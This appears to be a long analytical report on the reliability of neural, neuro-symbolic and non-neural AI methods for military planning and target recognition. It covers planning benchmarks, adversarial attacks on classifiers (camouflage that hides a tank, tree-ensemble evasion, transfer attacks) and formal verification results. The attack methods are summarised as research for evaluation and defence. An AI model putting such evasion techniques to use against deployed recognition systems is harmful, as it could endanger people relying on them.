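|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 34 | 21 | 29 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 44 | 38 | 23 |
| Floortile (painting floors) | 25 | 10 | 21 |
| Miconic (running lifts) | 36 | 35 | 45 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 16 | 14 | 31 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 15 | 15 | 22 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 45 | 45 | 30 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 30 | 27 | 33 |
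| **All 360** | **245** | **205** | **234** |
| **All 360 with random names** | **231** | **152** | **234** |

Gemini solved more problems overall, but the planner did better on four of the eight kinds of problem. Two of these, exploring with rovers and delivering packages, are the closest to military work. An armed force could also run several planners at once. Using the best of the three planners for each kind of problem would solve 253, slightly more than Gemini.

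Recognising familiar puzzles does not fully explain the improvement. When all the names were replaced with random strings, Gemini still recognised some puzzles, such as Sokoban, from their structure. But it never identified four of the other kinds, and on those it solved only seven fewer problems than it had with the original names.

*SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports the opposite of the 2024 result. GPT-5.2 solved all 48 Blocksworld problems, while Fast Downward solved 13 within its 300-second limit. *SafeGen-LLM* deliberately used problems that would strain a planner, whereas the 600 problems of 2024 had at most five blocks. Each comparison therefore favours one side, and neither gives a general ranking.

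The language models need far more computing power than the planners. DeepSeek-R1, one of the models that Corrêa and colleagues tested, requires more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory, while each planner had about eight gigabytes of ordinary memory. A headquarters could use such a model through a data centre, but a vehicle would lose access to it if its radio link failed.

Smaller models are much weaker. In the *SafeGen-LLM* tests, GPT-5 Nano solved only 18 per cent of Blocksworld problems with safety rules. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested open models with up to 27 billion weights. The larger models were better at judging whether an action was possible, but hardly better at working out which situations could ever be reached.

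Improvements in language models have now carried over to harder planning problems. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 problems, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Carchidi's argument therefore holds only in part, because he wrote in March 2026 that such improvements do not reliably carry over to harder problems of the same kind.

His argument about guarantees still holds. Gemini failed on 115 problems and the planner Scorpion Maidu on 126, but a planner normally fails by running out of time or memory, so its users know they have no plan. A language model can instead return a plan that looks complete but doesn't work. Checking a plan is much easier than finding one, because a checker only has to go through the steps in order and test each one's preconditions. An armed force could therefore let a language model propose the plan and a symbolic program check it, which is a simple neuro-symbolic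 hybrid.

### Rules that check a network's output

Hagos and Rawat give a general formula for the output of one unit in a hybrid:

*y* = *g*( *f*(Σ *w* × *x* + *b*), *z* )

The inner part, *f*(Σ *w* × *x* + *b*), is an ordinary artificial neuron. The rule or outside fact is *z*, and *g* combines it with the neuron's output. For example, if a network gives the label "launcher" a score of 0.9 but *z* is the fact that the object is inside a hospital compound, *g* might withhold the label and alert an officer. The formula doesn't specify *g*, and hybrids differ mainly in the function they use for it.

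In the simplest design, the rules only accept or reject the network's finished answer. Valmeekam and colleagues did this with o1-preview by sending each failed plan back with a description of the fault. The share of long Blocksworld problems it solved rose from under 24 per cent to 98.2 per cent within seven rounds. Seven independent attempts without feedback would be expected to solve about 85 per cent at most, so the feedback seems to have helped.

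The success rate on Sokoban rose only from 12.7 to 43.6 per cent. The checker ensured that every accepted plan was valid, but the system found no valid plan for more than half of the problems. A military user would need a safe course of action for those cases, and a crew under fire may not have time for seven rounds of checking.

### Logic in training and machine-written proofs

Developers can also use rules to train the network. In the *SafeGen-LLM* experiments, a checking program graded each plan a model wrote during training. A plan that broke a safety rule always scored lower than one that obeyed the rules but missed the goal. Before training, Qwen3-14B, a small open model, solved at most 2 per cent of the problems in each of four categories. Afterwards it solved 88 to 100 per cent, and it broke a safety rule in one of 200 test problems.

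This is a large improvement but not a guarantee. With one failure in 200 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.4 per cent, and it could be higher on other kinds of problem. Adding a checker raised the trained model's average success rate from 95.5 to 97.5 per cent. The untrained model reached only 25 per cent with the same checker, so checking cannot make up for a network that hardly ever proposes a good plan.

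A newer design gives much stronger guarantees. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (Stein, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6-Sol to write a program to solve every problem of a given kind and a mathematical proof that the program always works. Lean, a small trusted program, then checked the proof. The model produced a valid program and proof for 12 of 13 kinds of problem. Lean rejects faulty proofs, so nobody has to trust the language model, and the finished program can run without it.

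People still have to specify which problems the proof should cover. In the Spanner puzzle, for example, a worker walks along a one-way path, picks up spanners that each work only once, and tightens nuts at the end. The proof can cover any number of nuts, but it assumes that all the usable spanners lie along the path. The 1984 objection still applies here, but less strongly, because the assumption is now written down and a reviewer can question it.

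The result also weakens the claim that only symbolic systems offer guarantees. A network helped produce the guarantee here, although a symbolic program had to confirm it.

### Networks that supply a planner's facts

In another common design, the network describes the situation and a planner decides what to do. When the source is written text, a language model has to translate it into the planner's formal language. The translation can be grammatically correct but describe the wrong problem, and the planner will then produce a correct plan for that problem instead of the intended one. On a test called Planetarium, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations had the right meaning, according to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026).

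This can make a hybrid worse than a language model alone. In *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and Shuai, 2026), adapted versions of several earlier translation methods scored up to 45.3 per cent with a planner, while language models that wrote the plans directly scored up to 74.5 per cent on the same problems. The paper's own method, in which the model repeatedly analyses and corrects its translation, did better than both. *TESS* (2026) notes that most methods combining language models with planners still deal mainly with small problems and struggle when there are many objects, as there would be in a city.

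DARPA's Assured Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning programme, ANSR, aims to make hybrids dependable enough for autonomous military systems. When DARPA announced it in 2022, the agency planned a demonstration in which an autonomous system would map friendly, hostile and neutral parties in a dense city. Much of the military literature, including Hagos and Rawat's survey, concerns what hybrids might achieve. The ammunition lorry can serve as a hypothetical example of how one would work in such a city:

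1. A drone photographs two junctions, A and B, each of which lies on a possible route from the depot to the outpost.
2. An image network finds a tank at B with a confidence of 0.9 and nothing at A.
3. A short program turns every detection above 0.5 into a fact, so it adds "threat at B" to the planner's file.
4. The action "drive from X to Y" now forbids any Y with a threat. The planner therefore chooses the route through A.
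5. A checker confirms each step, and the commander reads that the lorry will avoid B because the network reported a tank there.

Because each part does the work that suits it, nobody has to write rules about pixels or trust a network to obey the ban on driving towards a known threat. The commander can also challenge the plan, for example by asking how old the photograph of A is.

### An attack on the network's labels

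Suppose the enemy has hidden a second tank at A under a sheet with a pattern that makes the network miss it. Planners normally treat any fact missing from their file as false (the closed-world assumption). Because the network has reported nothing at A, the planner treats A as free of threats and sends the lorry there. The checker uses the same file, so it approves the plan. The lorry drives up to a tank, even though the system's explanation is clear and matches its reasoning exactly.

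The designer can make this less likely by having the action require the fact "Y inspected and clear", so that a blurred photograph or a missing report closes the route instead of opening it. This would not help if the network confidently labelled the covered tank as a market stall. It would also close many safe routes, so the lorry might have to wait for a scout.

Errors add up even when no enemy interferes. If a plan depends on 20 independent facts and the network gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, all 20 will be correct about 82 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent accuracy per fact, the figure falls to 36 per cent. Not every wrong fact would ruin the plan, but proving the planner correct does not reduce these errors.

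Rules can make an attack harder when they compare data from several sensors that an enemy cannot easily fool together. A rule might reject the label "market stall" if a thermal camera detects a hot engine, or if radar recorded the object moving at 40 kilometres an hour ten minutes earlier. This works only if someone has thought of the rule, and it creates a new weakness, because the enemy could plant contradictory evidence at every junction until the system no longer recommended any route.

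The planning experiments measured mistakes without an attacker, so their scores don't show how well hybrids resist attack. A useful test would present the same disguised vehicles to a network alone and to a hybrid containing that network. The attacker would need to study the rules and adapt the attack to them, because a rule that switches abruptly between "accept" and "reject" can hide the gradients that standard attacks use.

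Carchidi and Cummings are therefore each right about a different part of such a system. Symbolic checks greatly improved planning, where a program could test the answer against an exact specification. Cummings's claim that combining the two approaches will not fix brittleness is more convincing for perception, where no program can check the label "market stall" without more evidence of what is there.

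### Carchidi's case for public funding

Carchidi's case for spending $1.5 billion rests partly on planning, but he also cites a February 2025 study that removed ambiguous questions from older tests so that a perfect score was possible. On most of these tests, none of the language models got every question right. Those models are now old, but the study supports his point that high average scores can hide simple mistakes.

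Besides the main research budget, he wants the National Science Foundation to spend $80 million to $100 million over five years on an institute for one application of neuro-symbolic AI. He also proposes a working group to develop new performance measures, because he expects fixed sets of test questions to reveal little about safety in use. Another group would decide whether civilian systems need "autonomy readiness levels", modelled on the Pentagon's scale for technological maturity.

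He considers the objection that the United States is competing with China to build the most capable models and should not be distracted by narrow uses. He replies that capability is of little use in sensitive work until people can trust it, and compares an untrustworthy model to an airline on which one flight in five crashes. The comparison is fair for a system that acts alone, but less fair for one whose proposals a person or a checker can reject before anyone is hurt.

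He also argues that some new design could replace the networks behind today's language models and make research on interpreting those networks obsolete. This is a good reason to invest in checkers and formal specifications in particular, because they can test a plan whatever kind of program produced it.

The newest results make it less clear how much public money such research needs. Stein and colleagues, a university team, obtained their proofs with a commercial language model only six months after Carchidi's report. Companies already have strong reasons to improve models that write plans and programs, but less reason to collect pictures of camouflaged launchers or to test whether an enemy can corrupt the facts a military planner receives. Public money would probably add more in those two areas.

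## Decision trees, prototypes and other non-neural learners

A planner or a fuzzy rule tree needs another program to turn images into labels. Several methods simpler than deep networks can learn to do this from examples. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) argues that such methods, including decision trees and linear models, are easier to understand than deep networks and "inherently more resilient" to attack. Small models of this kind are easy to read, but the resilience claim fails for large collections of decision trees, which were easier to fool than a small neural network of almost the same accuracy.

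### How the simpler learners decide

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input. A tree that sorts radar contacts might first test whether the speed is above 30 metres a second and then whether the altitude is above 500 metres. Each path through the tests ends at a leaf, which holds a label. Training picks the tests that best separate the labelled examples. A random forest trains many trees on different random samples of the data and takes a majority vote. Boosting builds trees in sequence, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and adds up their scores.

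A support vector machine places the boundary between two classes as far as it can from the nearest training examples. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum of the inputs, like the linear model that an attacker could defeat by moving every pixel by 0.01. A common curved version compares the input *x* with stored training examples *x*ᵢ:

score = *b* + Σ *a*ᵢ × exp(−γ‖*x* − *x*ᵢ‖²)

Here ‖*x* − *x*ᵢ‖ is the L2 distance between *x* and *x*ᵢ. The exponential converts this distance into a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance grows, and γ sets how fast it falls. The weight *a*ᵢ is positive for examples of one class and negative for examples of the other. The sign of the score gives the label.

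A nearest-neighbour program stores labelled examples and gives a new input the label of the closest one, or the majority label of the closest few. A nearest-prototype method stores only a few typical examples of each class.

A Tsetlin machine learns rules called clauses, each of which requires some yes-or-no features to be present and others to be absent. In an example from *Verifying Properties of Tsetlin Machines* (Przybysz, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2023), one clause votes "positive" if a film review contains "truly" but not "depressive", "long" or "worst". The machine adds up the votes of all its clauses.

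Hyperdimensional computing converts each input into a hypervector, a list of thousands of numbers that are each +1 or −1. Yang and Ren (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Brain-Inspired Hyperdimensional Computing-Based Classifiers*, built such a classifier for handwritten digits. They gave each of the 784 pixel positions a random hypervector of 10,000 numbers, and gave each brightness level its own hypervector. The classifier multiplies the two hypervectors for every pixel, adds up the 784 results and keeps only the sign of each total. It combines the training images of each digit into a class hypervector in a similar way. It then gives a new image the label of the class hypervector that differs from the image's own in the fewest places. Two unrelated hypervectors differ in about 5,000 places, give or take 50, so even a modest match is unlikely to be chance. *Compiler-Driven Approximation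 Tuning for Hyperdimensional Computing* (2026) recommends the method for uses where robustness and interpretability are critical.

### Attacks on trees

If the radar tree labels contacts above 30 metres a second "drone" and slower ones "bird", a drone that slows from 30.1 to 29.9 metres a second is relabelled "bird". A forest can have the same problem. Five trees with thresholds of 27, 28.5, 30, 31 and 33 metres a second give "drone" three votes at 30.1 and only two at 29.9, so the majority label also changes at 30.

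Every classifier must change its answer somewhere, so even a good one can make a mistake at 29.9 metres a second. A method is fragile if ordinary inputs that a person would find easy also lie very close to a change of label. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, measured this for several learners on the task of telling a handwritten 2 from a 6. They trained a model of 1,000 boosted trees, a random forest of 80 trees, a support vector machine with a curved boundary, a neural network with three hidden layers and some simpler models. The first four each misclassified only four or five of the 1,990 test images.

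The researchers then took 100 images that every model had classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would fool each model. They measured the size of a change in four ways, including the number of altered pixels and the L2 and L∞ norms. The boosted trees and the random forest were the easiest to fool by all four measures. The curved support vector machine appeared to be the hardest.

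The comparison slightly favours the neural network and the curved support vector machine. A solver found the smallest possible change for the trees, but for the other two the researchers had to use searches that might have missed a smaller one. However, the solver also gave exact results for a shallow network, which resisted attack about as well as the deeper one and better than the trees, so the difference in search methods doesn't explain the trees' poor result. The networks were tiny by current standards, though, and telling 2 from 6 is an easy task.

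Trees did so badly partly because they use thresholds. A tree's score can change completely when one pixel crosses a threshold by a tiny amount, and an attacker can push several pixels across thresholds at once. The curved support vector machine responds gradually. With this experiment's setting (γ = 0.04), a stored image at a distance of 5 from the input has a similarity of 0.37, and moving the input 0.1 further away lowers that only to 0.35.

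Standard attacks on neural networks follow the slope of the model's output, so they do not work on trees, whose output is flat between thresholds. A tester who tried only those attacks would wrongly conclude that trees are robust, the same mistake that made some neural defences look effective. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) describes an attack designed for trees. The attack starts with an image that already fools the model and moves it towards the original by changing the leaf it reaches in one tree at a time.

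On an ensemble with 200 trees for each of the ten digits, this took 0.237 seconds per image, compared with 375 seconds for the exact solver. Its largest pixel change was about twice the smallest possible one. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) has since used ten datasets to test ways to speed up attacks on many inputs to the same model.

In one of Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh's tests on boosted trees, a slower version of their search fooled the digit classifier with an average L2 change of 0.081, equivalent to changing a single pixel by about 8 per cent of the brightness range. On HIGGS, a table of particle-physics measurements, the average was 0.008. Trees can therefore be fragile even when the input is a short list of measurements rather than an image. This may be partly because the HIGGS classes overlap, which would put many ordinary cases near a decision boundary.

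### Attacks on hyperdimensional classifiers and Tsetlin machines

Yang and Ren attacked their digit classifier without access to its hypervectors. They sent it altered images, observed how far each one was from every class, and used a genetic algorithm to improve the alterations. The attack succeeded on 78 per cent of the images the classifier had originally labelled correctly. In one case, it made the classifier label a 6 as a 2 by changing nine of the 784 pixels, none by more than 16 per cent of the brightness range.

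The attack was usually less subtle than in the nine-pixel case. In another set of ten examples, it changed between 160 and 289 pixels, some by more than 90 per cent of the range, although people could still read the digits. Yang and Ren tested only one simple task, so their success rate may not apply to other data.

Supporters' claims of robustness mostly concern random faults. If a hardware error flips 100 of the 10,000 elements at random, the distances to the classes change by similar amounts and the closest class usually stays the same. An attacker instead looks for changes that favour one wrong class. *HDXplore* (Thapa, Ma and Jiao, 2021) found thousands of errors by making small changes to inputs and checking whether several hyperdimensional models still agreed. Retraining on those cases raised accuracy by up to 9 per cent.

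Tsetlin machines have a similar weakness. Przybysz and colleagues converted images of digits to black and white and tested whether flipping pixels could change the answer of the machine responsible for that digit. In their largest model, flipping a single pixel could change the answer for 16 of 200 images. For film reviews, adding or removing one word, which would rarely change a reader's opinion of a review, could change the answer for 44 of 100 reviews that the model had classified correctly.

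### Attacks that carry over from neural networks

Examples that fool a neural network can also fool other kinds of model, so an enemy may not need a separate attack for each. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that support vector machines, decision trees, logistic regression and a mixed group of models were considerably more vulnerable than neural networks and nearest-neighbour programs to examples made for a different kind of model. An enemy's existing attacks might therefore still work after a forest of decision trees replaced a neural network.

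*Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (2020) reports the same for nearest neighbours but found that decision trees also resisted well. That experiment used targeted attacks, which succeed only if they produce one particular wrong label, and its inputs were features calculated from body-worn sensor data. The results are compatible because a tree might avoid the label the attacker wanted and still give another wrong one.

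Adversarial examples can also transfer better in one direction than the other between two methods. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) trained 50 neural networks on handwritten digits. Examples designed to fool support vector machines fooled the networks only slightly more often than random changes of the same size. Examples designed to fool the networks were much more effective against support vector machines than random changes were.

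The highest transfer rate comes from loan applications. *Explaining Deep Learning Models with Constrained Adversarial Examples* (2019) searched for changes to an application that would reverse a network's decision. On average, 86.1 per cent of the changes it found also reversed the decision of a random forest of 100 trees. This figure may overstate how often both models were fooled, because some changes, such as a better repayment record, could be good reasons to reverse the decision. The result still suggests that two very different learners can draw similar decision boundaries when they learn from the same data.

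### Robust training and proofs

Developers can train trees, like networks, on examples altered to fool them. At each step of boosting, Kantchelian and colleagues changed up to 28 pixels in every training image to confuse the current model, then added the altered images to the training set with their correct labels. They trained the final model on more than 11 million altered images. It made one fewer error on the ordinary test than the original trees, and was harder to fool than the curved support vector machine, as measured by the number of pixels that had to be altered.

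By the other three measures of size, however, the hardened model was easier to fool than the original. Hardening made it more resistant to large changes to a few pixels but more vulnerable to small changes to many pixels. Its good result is also less certain than the original trees' score, because the solver could not find the smallest possible attack even after a day, so the researchers used the best one it found in an hour.

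Robustness is easy to prove for a single tree. Each leaf covers a box-shaped region of inputs, so a program can measure the distance from an image to every box with a different label. The shortest distance is the size of the smallest successful attack. In an ensemble, the program has to consider combinations of one leaf from each tree. With 1,000 trees of 16 leaves each, there are 16¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10¹²⁰⁴. Most contain contradictory tests, though, and a solver can rule out many together.

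Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. At 375 seconds per image, exact answers for 1,000 images would take more than four days on one machine. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh list faster exact methods for single trees, boosted trees with only one test each, and ensembles in which every input and every tree's output has only two possible values. The last of these methods is only about four times faster than the general solver. For other ensembles, some methods calculate a change size that is guaranteed to be safe but may be smaller than the true limit.

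Robust training can use such guarantees directly. In 2019 Andriushchenko and Hein trained boosted trees to minimise an upper bound on their errors under attack, and proved an accuracy of about 25 per cent on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8/255 to pixel values. The certified network from 2020 on the RobustBench leaderboard reached 32.24 per cent for changes of the same size. Both figures are far too low for a targeting system, and the trees have no advantage over the network.

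Przybysz and colleagues compared their proofs for a Tsetlin machine with published results for a binarised neural network, whose weights and signals take only two values. Both models classified digits on cluttered backgrounds, and the checking program had five minutes for each image. The Tsetlin machine was more accurate, at 81.6 per cent compared with 70 per cent for the neural network.

| Pixels the attacker may flip | Tsetlin machine: checks finished | Proven robust, of those finished | Binarised network: checks finished | Proven robust, of those finished |
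|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 145 (73%) | 191 | 138 (72%) |
| 3 | 116 | 14 (12%) | 107 | 20 (19%) |

The guarantees were about equal with one flipped pixel, and the network did somewhat better with three. Small differences mean little, though, because the tests ran on different computers and the researchers could not rerun the network, whose code was not public. Verification became much harder as the models grew. For the largest Tsetlin machine, on plain digits, the program finished only seven of 200 checks with three flipped pixels and none with five.

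Nearest-prototype methods allow much cheaper proofs. Let *a* be the closest prototype to the image *x*, and *b* a prototype with a different label. The image has to cross the midpoint between *a* and *b* before it can be closer to *b*, so no change with an L2 size below *R* can bring that about:

*R* = (‖*x* − *b*‖² − ‖*x* − *a*‖²) / (2‖*a* − *b*‖)

Suppose a radar image is at a distance of 6 from the tank prototype and 8 from the lorry prototype, and the prototypes are 10 apart. Then *R* is (64 − 36)/20 = 1.4. The developer repeats the calculation for every prototype with a wrong label, and any change to the image smaller than the smallest result is guaranteed not to alter the label. But an attacker who can change every pixel of a 128 by 128 image can make a change of size 1.4 by altering each pixel by only about 1.4/128 = 0.011. A guarantee that is easy to compute may therefore be very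 weak when the input has thousands of numbers.

### Repeatable training and readability

Some of these learners do better than neural networks on repeatability, but several of them depend on random choices.

| Method | Does training repeat exactly? | Can a person read a model of realistic size? |
|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | Yes, if the program settles ties by a fixed rule | Yes, if it has a few dozen tests |
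| Random forest | Only with a fixed seed | No |
| Boosted trees | Yes, if the developer uses no random sampling and a fixed order of arithmetic | No: 1,000 trees of depth 4 can contain 15,000 tests |
| Support vector machine | Yes, apart from rounding, because there is one best solution | The weights of a linear one, but not the sum of similarities in a curved one |
| Nearest neighbour | Yes, because the program only stores the examples | A person can look at the matching example |
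| Tsetlin machine | Only with a fixed seed | Single clauses at most |
| Hyperdimensional classifier | Only with fixed random lists | No, because single elements have no meaning |

Przybysz and colleagues trained two Tsetlin machines on film reviews with the same settings. Both were 82.53 per cent accurate, but a solver showed that they were not equivalent, and they disagreed on one of 100 test reviews. Critics object to this kind of difference in neural networks, though here the disagreement was small and the solver could detect the difference.

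Clauses in these machines were also much longer than the one about "truly" and "depressive". Each machine had 1,000 clauses averaging about 174 conditions, or some 174,000 conditions in all. A person could check why one clause had voted on a review, but could hardly predict the vote of the whole machine.

Yang and Ren's classifier initially lacked repeatable inference as well. When the 784 numbers for an element added up to exactly zero, the program chose +1 or −1 at random. As with 784 coin tosses, this happens for about 3 per cent of the elements, or nearly 300 of the 10,000. When each test image was classified 1,000 times, about 70 per cent of the images always received the right label and about 15 per cent almost never did. The labels of the remaining 15 per cent or so changed between attempts. Always choosing the same sign for a zero sum removes the problem.

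A nearest-neighbour program can show an operator the stored picture that determined the label, which is more useful than a long list of rules because the operator can notice when the supposed match looks nothing like the new image. The explanation is only partial, because the distance adds up differences across thousands of pixels and the operator cannot see which ones mattered. Rudin's argument for interpretable models therefore supports a short decision tree much better than a large forest, even though both consist of readable tests.

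### Accuracy on digits and tables

On simple images, the better non-neural learners come close to neural networks. Przybysz and colleagues report 99.3 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits for a large Tsetlin machine and 97.46 per cent for a binarised network. When three-quarters of the test images came from a corrupted set, the scores were 81.2 and 77.2 per cent. One of the researchers, Ole-Christoffer Granmo, invented the Tsetlin machine. A binarised network is also a weak baseline, since the ordinary small networks that Le and Cao trained on handwritten digits averaged 99.5 per cent.

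*Drop Clause* (Sharma, Yadav and colleagues, 2021) describes an improved Tsetlin machine as competitive with a version of AlexNet, whose design was already nine years old. The original paper, *The Tsetlin Machine* (2018), reports that the method's lead over neural networks grew as training data became scarcer. This would be valuable for recognising rare enemy equipment, but the result comes from an artificial puzzle with many irrelevant inputs and may not apply to photographs of such equipment.

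Hyperdimensional classifiers use little energy and memory, but they learn complicated tasks less well than neural networks. Ma and Jiao (2022), in *Hyperdimensional Computing vs. Neural Networks*, trained a very small neural network and derived the hypervectors from it, which improved accuracy by up to 21 per cent over a conventional hyperdimensional model. A classifier built this way is no longer independent of neural networks.

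Decision trees compete best with neural networks on tables of named measurements. Grinsztajn and colleagues found in 2022 that tree ensembles still outperformed deep networks on tables with about 10,000 rows. In 2025 Hollmann and colleagues reported better results than boosted trees on tables up to that size with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on millions of artificial tables. Either method could suit a system that classifies radar contacts by speed, altitude and heading. A tree ensemble is a serious alternative there if the developer also tests it with attacks designed for trees.

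### Accuracy on military radar images

Researchers have tested both neural and non-neural learners on MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten types of ground vehicle, including the T-72 tank. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, compared published results on the most common ten-vehicle test. Convolutional networks were about 4 per cent more accurate than sparse-representation methods, which are closely related to prototype methods and describe a new image as a combination of a few stored ones. Systems that relied on hand-designed features, usually with a support vector machine or nearest neighbours, tended to score lower still, although one that used a form of support vector machine ranked among the leaders.

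Scores from separate studies suggest a larger gap. A deep network in *Deep Learning for End-to-End Automatic Target Recognition from Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2018) labelled 2,409 of 2,420 test images correctly, or 99.55 per cent. *A Multiple Radar Approach for Automatic Target Recognition of Aircraft* (2017) cites a support vector machine that reached 90.7 per cent on MSTAR. At that rate, it would mislabel about 225 of 2,420 images, compared with the deep network's 11.

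But Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf counted more than 17 versions of the standard tests, so the two figures may come from tests of different difficulty. Some older methods also exceeded 90.7 per cent. *Exploring Deep Learning Methods for Classification of SAR Images* (2023) cites a support vector machine from 1999 that reached 93.4 per cent on three vehicle types, and a later study that reached 98 per cent on eight types by combining extracted features with common classifiers. In a more direct comparison in *PAHD* (2024), which included a support vector machine with hand-designed filters, a neural network came first with 99.2 per cent.

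High scores on MSTAR are weak evidence that any of these systems would work in battle. The standard test uses training images taken from 17 degrees above the horizontal and test images taken from 15 degrees. That is a much smaller change than the one that caused the Air Force's missile-recognition program to fail. The backgrounds in the two sets are also so similar that a classifier can often identify the vehicle even after it has been removed from the image. Any method that learns from these images can pick up this shortcut, so using a support vector machine instead of a neural network would not remove the risk.

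Radar systems are also harder to divide into neural and non-neural than the argument for replacement implies. On full-size images, the two most accurate methods in the survey took their features from VGG, a deep network trained on ordinary photographs. Kechagias-Stamatis had earlier passed VGG's features to a nearest-neighbour program, which chose the label. An operator could inspect the stored vehicle that the program matched, but an attacker could still change the match by altering the pixels that VGG processes.

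## Keeping the network and limiting what it can do

The main reply to the case against neural networks is that a system can be more reliable than its parts. Engineers can keep a network and, if it is small enough, prove what it will do. They can also add a simpler device that overrides the network before it breaks a safety limit. This works well for flying an aircraft, where the limits concern quantities such as altitude. It works much less well for recognising targets, because no simple device can tell whether the network has labelled an object correctly.

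Suppose a network gives a dangerous command once in 100 hours of flight. The device that should correct it fails once in 10,000 attempts, the strictest limit in IEC 61508 for equipment that acts only occasionally. If the two failures are independent, the rate of uncorrected dangerous commands is

1/100 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 1,000,000 hours

The system is then 10,000 times safer than the network alone, but its risk of failure is still a thousand times aviation's strictest limit. The calculation is wrong if the conditions that make the network fail also make the device fail. Zhao and colleagues warn that a hard case is likely to do both, and in 2020 they wrote that working out how reliable each part must be was an open problem.

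### Proving what a small network will do

The best-known proofs concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks for a prototype, each with 300 units in six layers. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five pieces of advice, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the system follows the one with the lowest score.

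One property that researchers check covers cases where another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards the drone. The two are 1,500 to 1,800 feet (about 460 to 550 metres) apart, and both are flying at roughly 290 metres a second or more. In every such case, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

Proving this is difficult because each unit can be either on, passing its sum forward, or off, passing zero in place of a negative sum. For any fixed set of on units, the network does only linear arithmetic. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 10⁹⁰.

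Modern programs avoid most of these combinations by calculating ranges first and dividing the problem only where the ranges are too wide. Suppose an input *x* lies between −1 and 1. One unit outputs *x* when *x* is positive and zero otherwise, another outputs −*x* when *x* is negative and zero otherwise, and the network adds the two. Each output lies between 0 and 1, so the program calculates that the total lies between 0 and 2, which is too wide a range to prove that the total stays below 1.5. The program then considers positive and negative *x* separately. In each case at least one unit outputs zero, so the total is at most 1, which proves that it stays below 1.5.

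According to *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018), general-purpose solvers before 2017 could handle only networks with fewer than ten units. Their program, Reluplex, split a unit into its two cases only when necessary, and often avoided the split entirely. They used it to prove safety properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which contradicts Nick Ernest's claim that only fuzzy trees can be verified.

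The head-on proof only rules out the absurd advice "clear of conflict"; it does not show that the aircraft will miss each other. At those speeds they would meet in less than a second, so a turn would probably come too late. The 2017 study also left three of the networks out of this check. They handle aircraft that will not be at the same height for at least a minute, when "clear of conflict" may be the right answer.

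To prove that an aircraft stays safe, engineers have to include its motion in the calculation. The latest verification competition, held in July 2026, included 12 such checks on control tasks with two to six measured quantities. The best programs settled all 12, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. In another set, on the stability of a simulated drone, the two best programs settled all 80 checks. But a small network trained to imitate the physics generated that drone's motion, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as the imitation is accurate.

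### How large a network the proofs can handle

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 programs in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The original ACAS Xu checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 the three best programs settled all 186 checks, with at most 116 seconds for each. The table shows how the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, did on networks of different sizes.

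| Task | Input numbers | Weights | Checks | Proven | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, small photographs | 3,072 | about 70,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Road signs | 2,700–12,000 | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet16, ImageNet photographs | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

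The largest network, VGGNet16, had 138 million weights, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. But size is a poor guide to difficulty. The VGGNet16 checks ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes to all of them. The vision transformers are much smaller but contain more complicated functions, and 77 of their checks remained unsettled. These shares also do not show how often a proof would succeed on ordinary images, because the designers of several sets removed the easy cases. The winning team designed the transformer and CIFAR-100 sets.

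The property proved for ACAS Xu in the first row describes a situation in the air, whereas the proofs for photographs in the other rows certify robustness for only one picture at a time. Zhao and colleagues say that such evidence alone is not enough to justify claiming that the whole system is safe. The road-sign result is a warning for target recognition, since the winner found a successful attack in 36 of 45 checks and proved none of the other nine.

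The programs that produce the proofs can also be wrong. The organisers counted one incorrect answer from the winner and 94 from the program in fourth place, although the count includes invalid counterexamples, which are less dangerous than false proofs. One program reported proofs for all 200 transformer checks, 77 more than the winner. The designers of that set had already removed most pictures with a known attack, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed. A proof also may not hold for the real network because of rounding, since many programs assume exact arithmetic while a real network calculates with rounded numbers.

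The organisers eventually want every program to produce a proof that a separate checker can confirm. Such proofs would matter even more if other developers work the way the second-place team did, building its program in two months with an AI coding tool. That program gave no incorrect answers in the competition.

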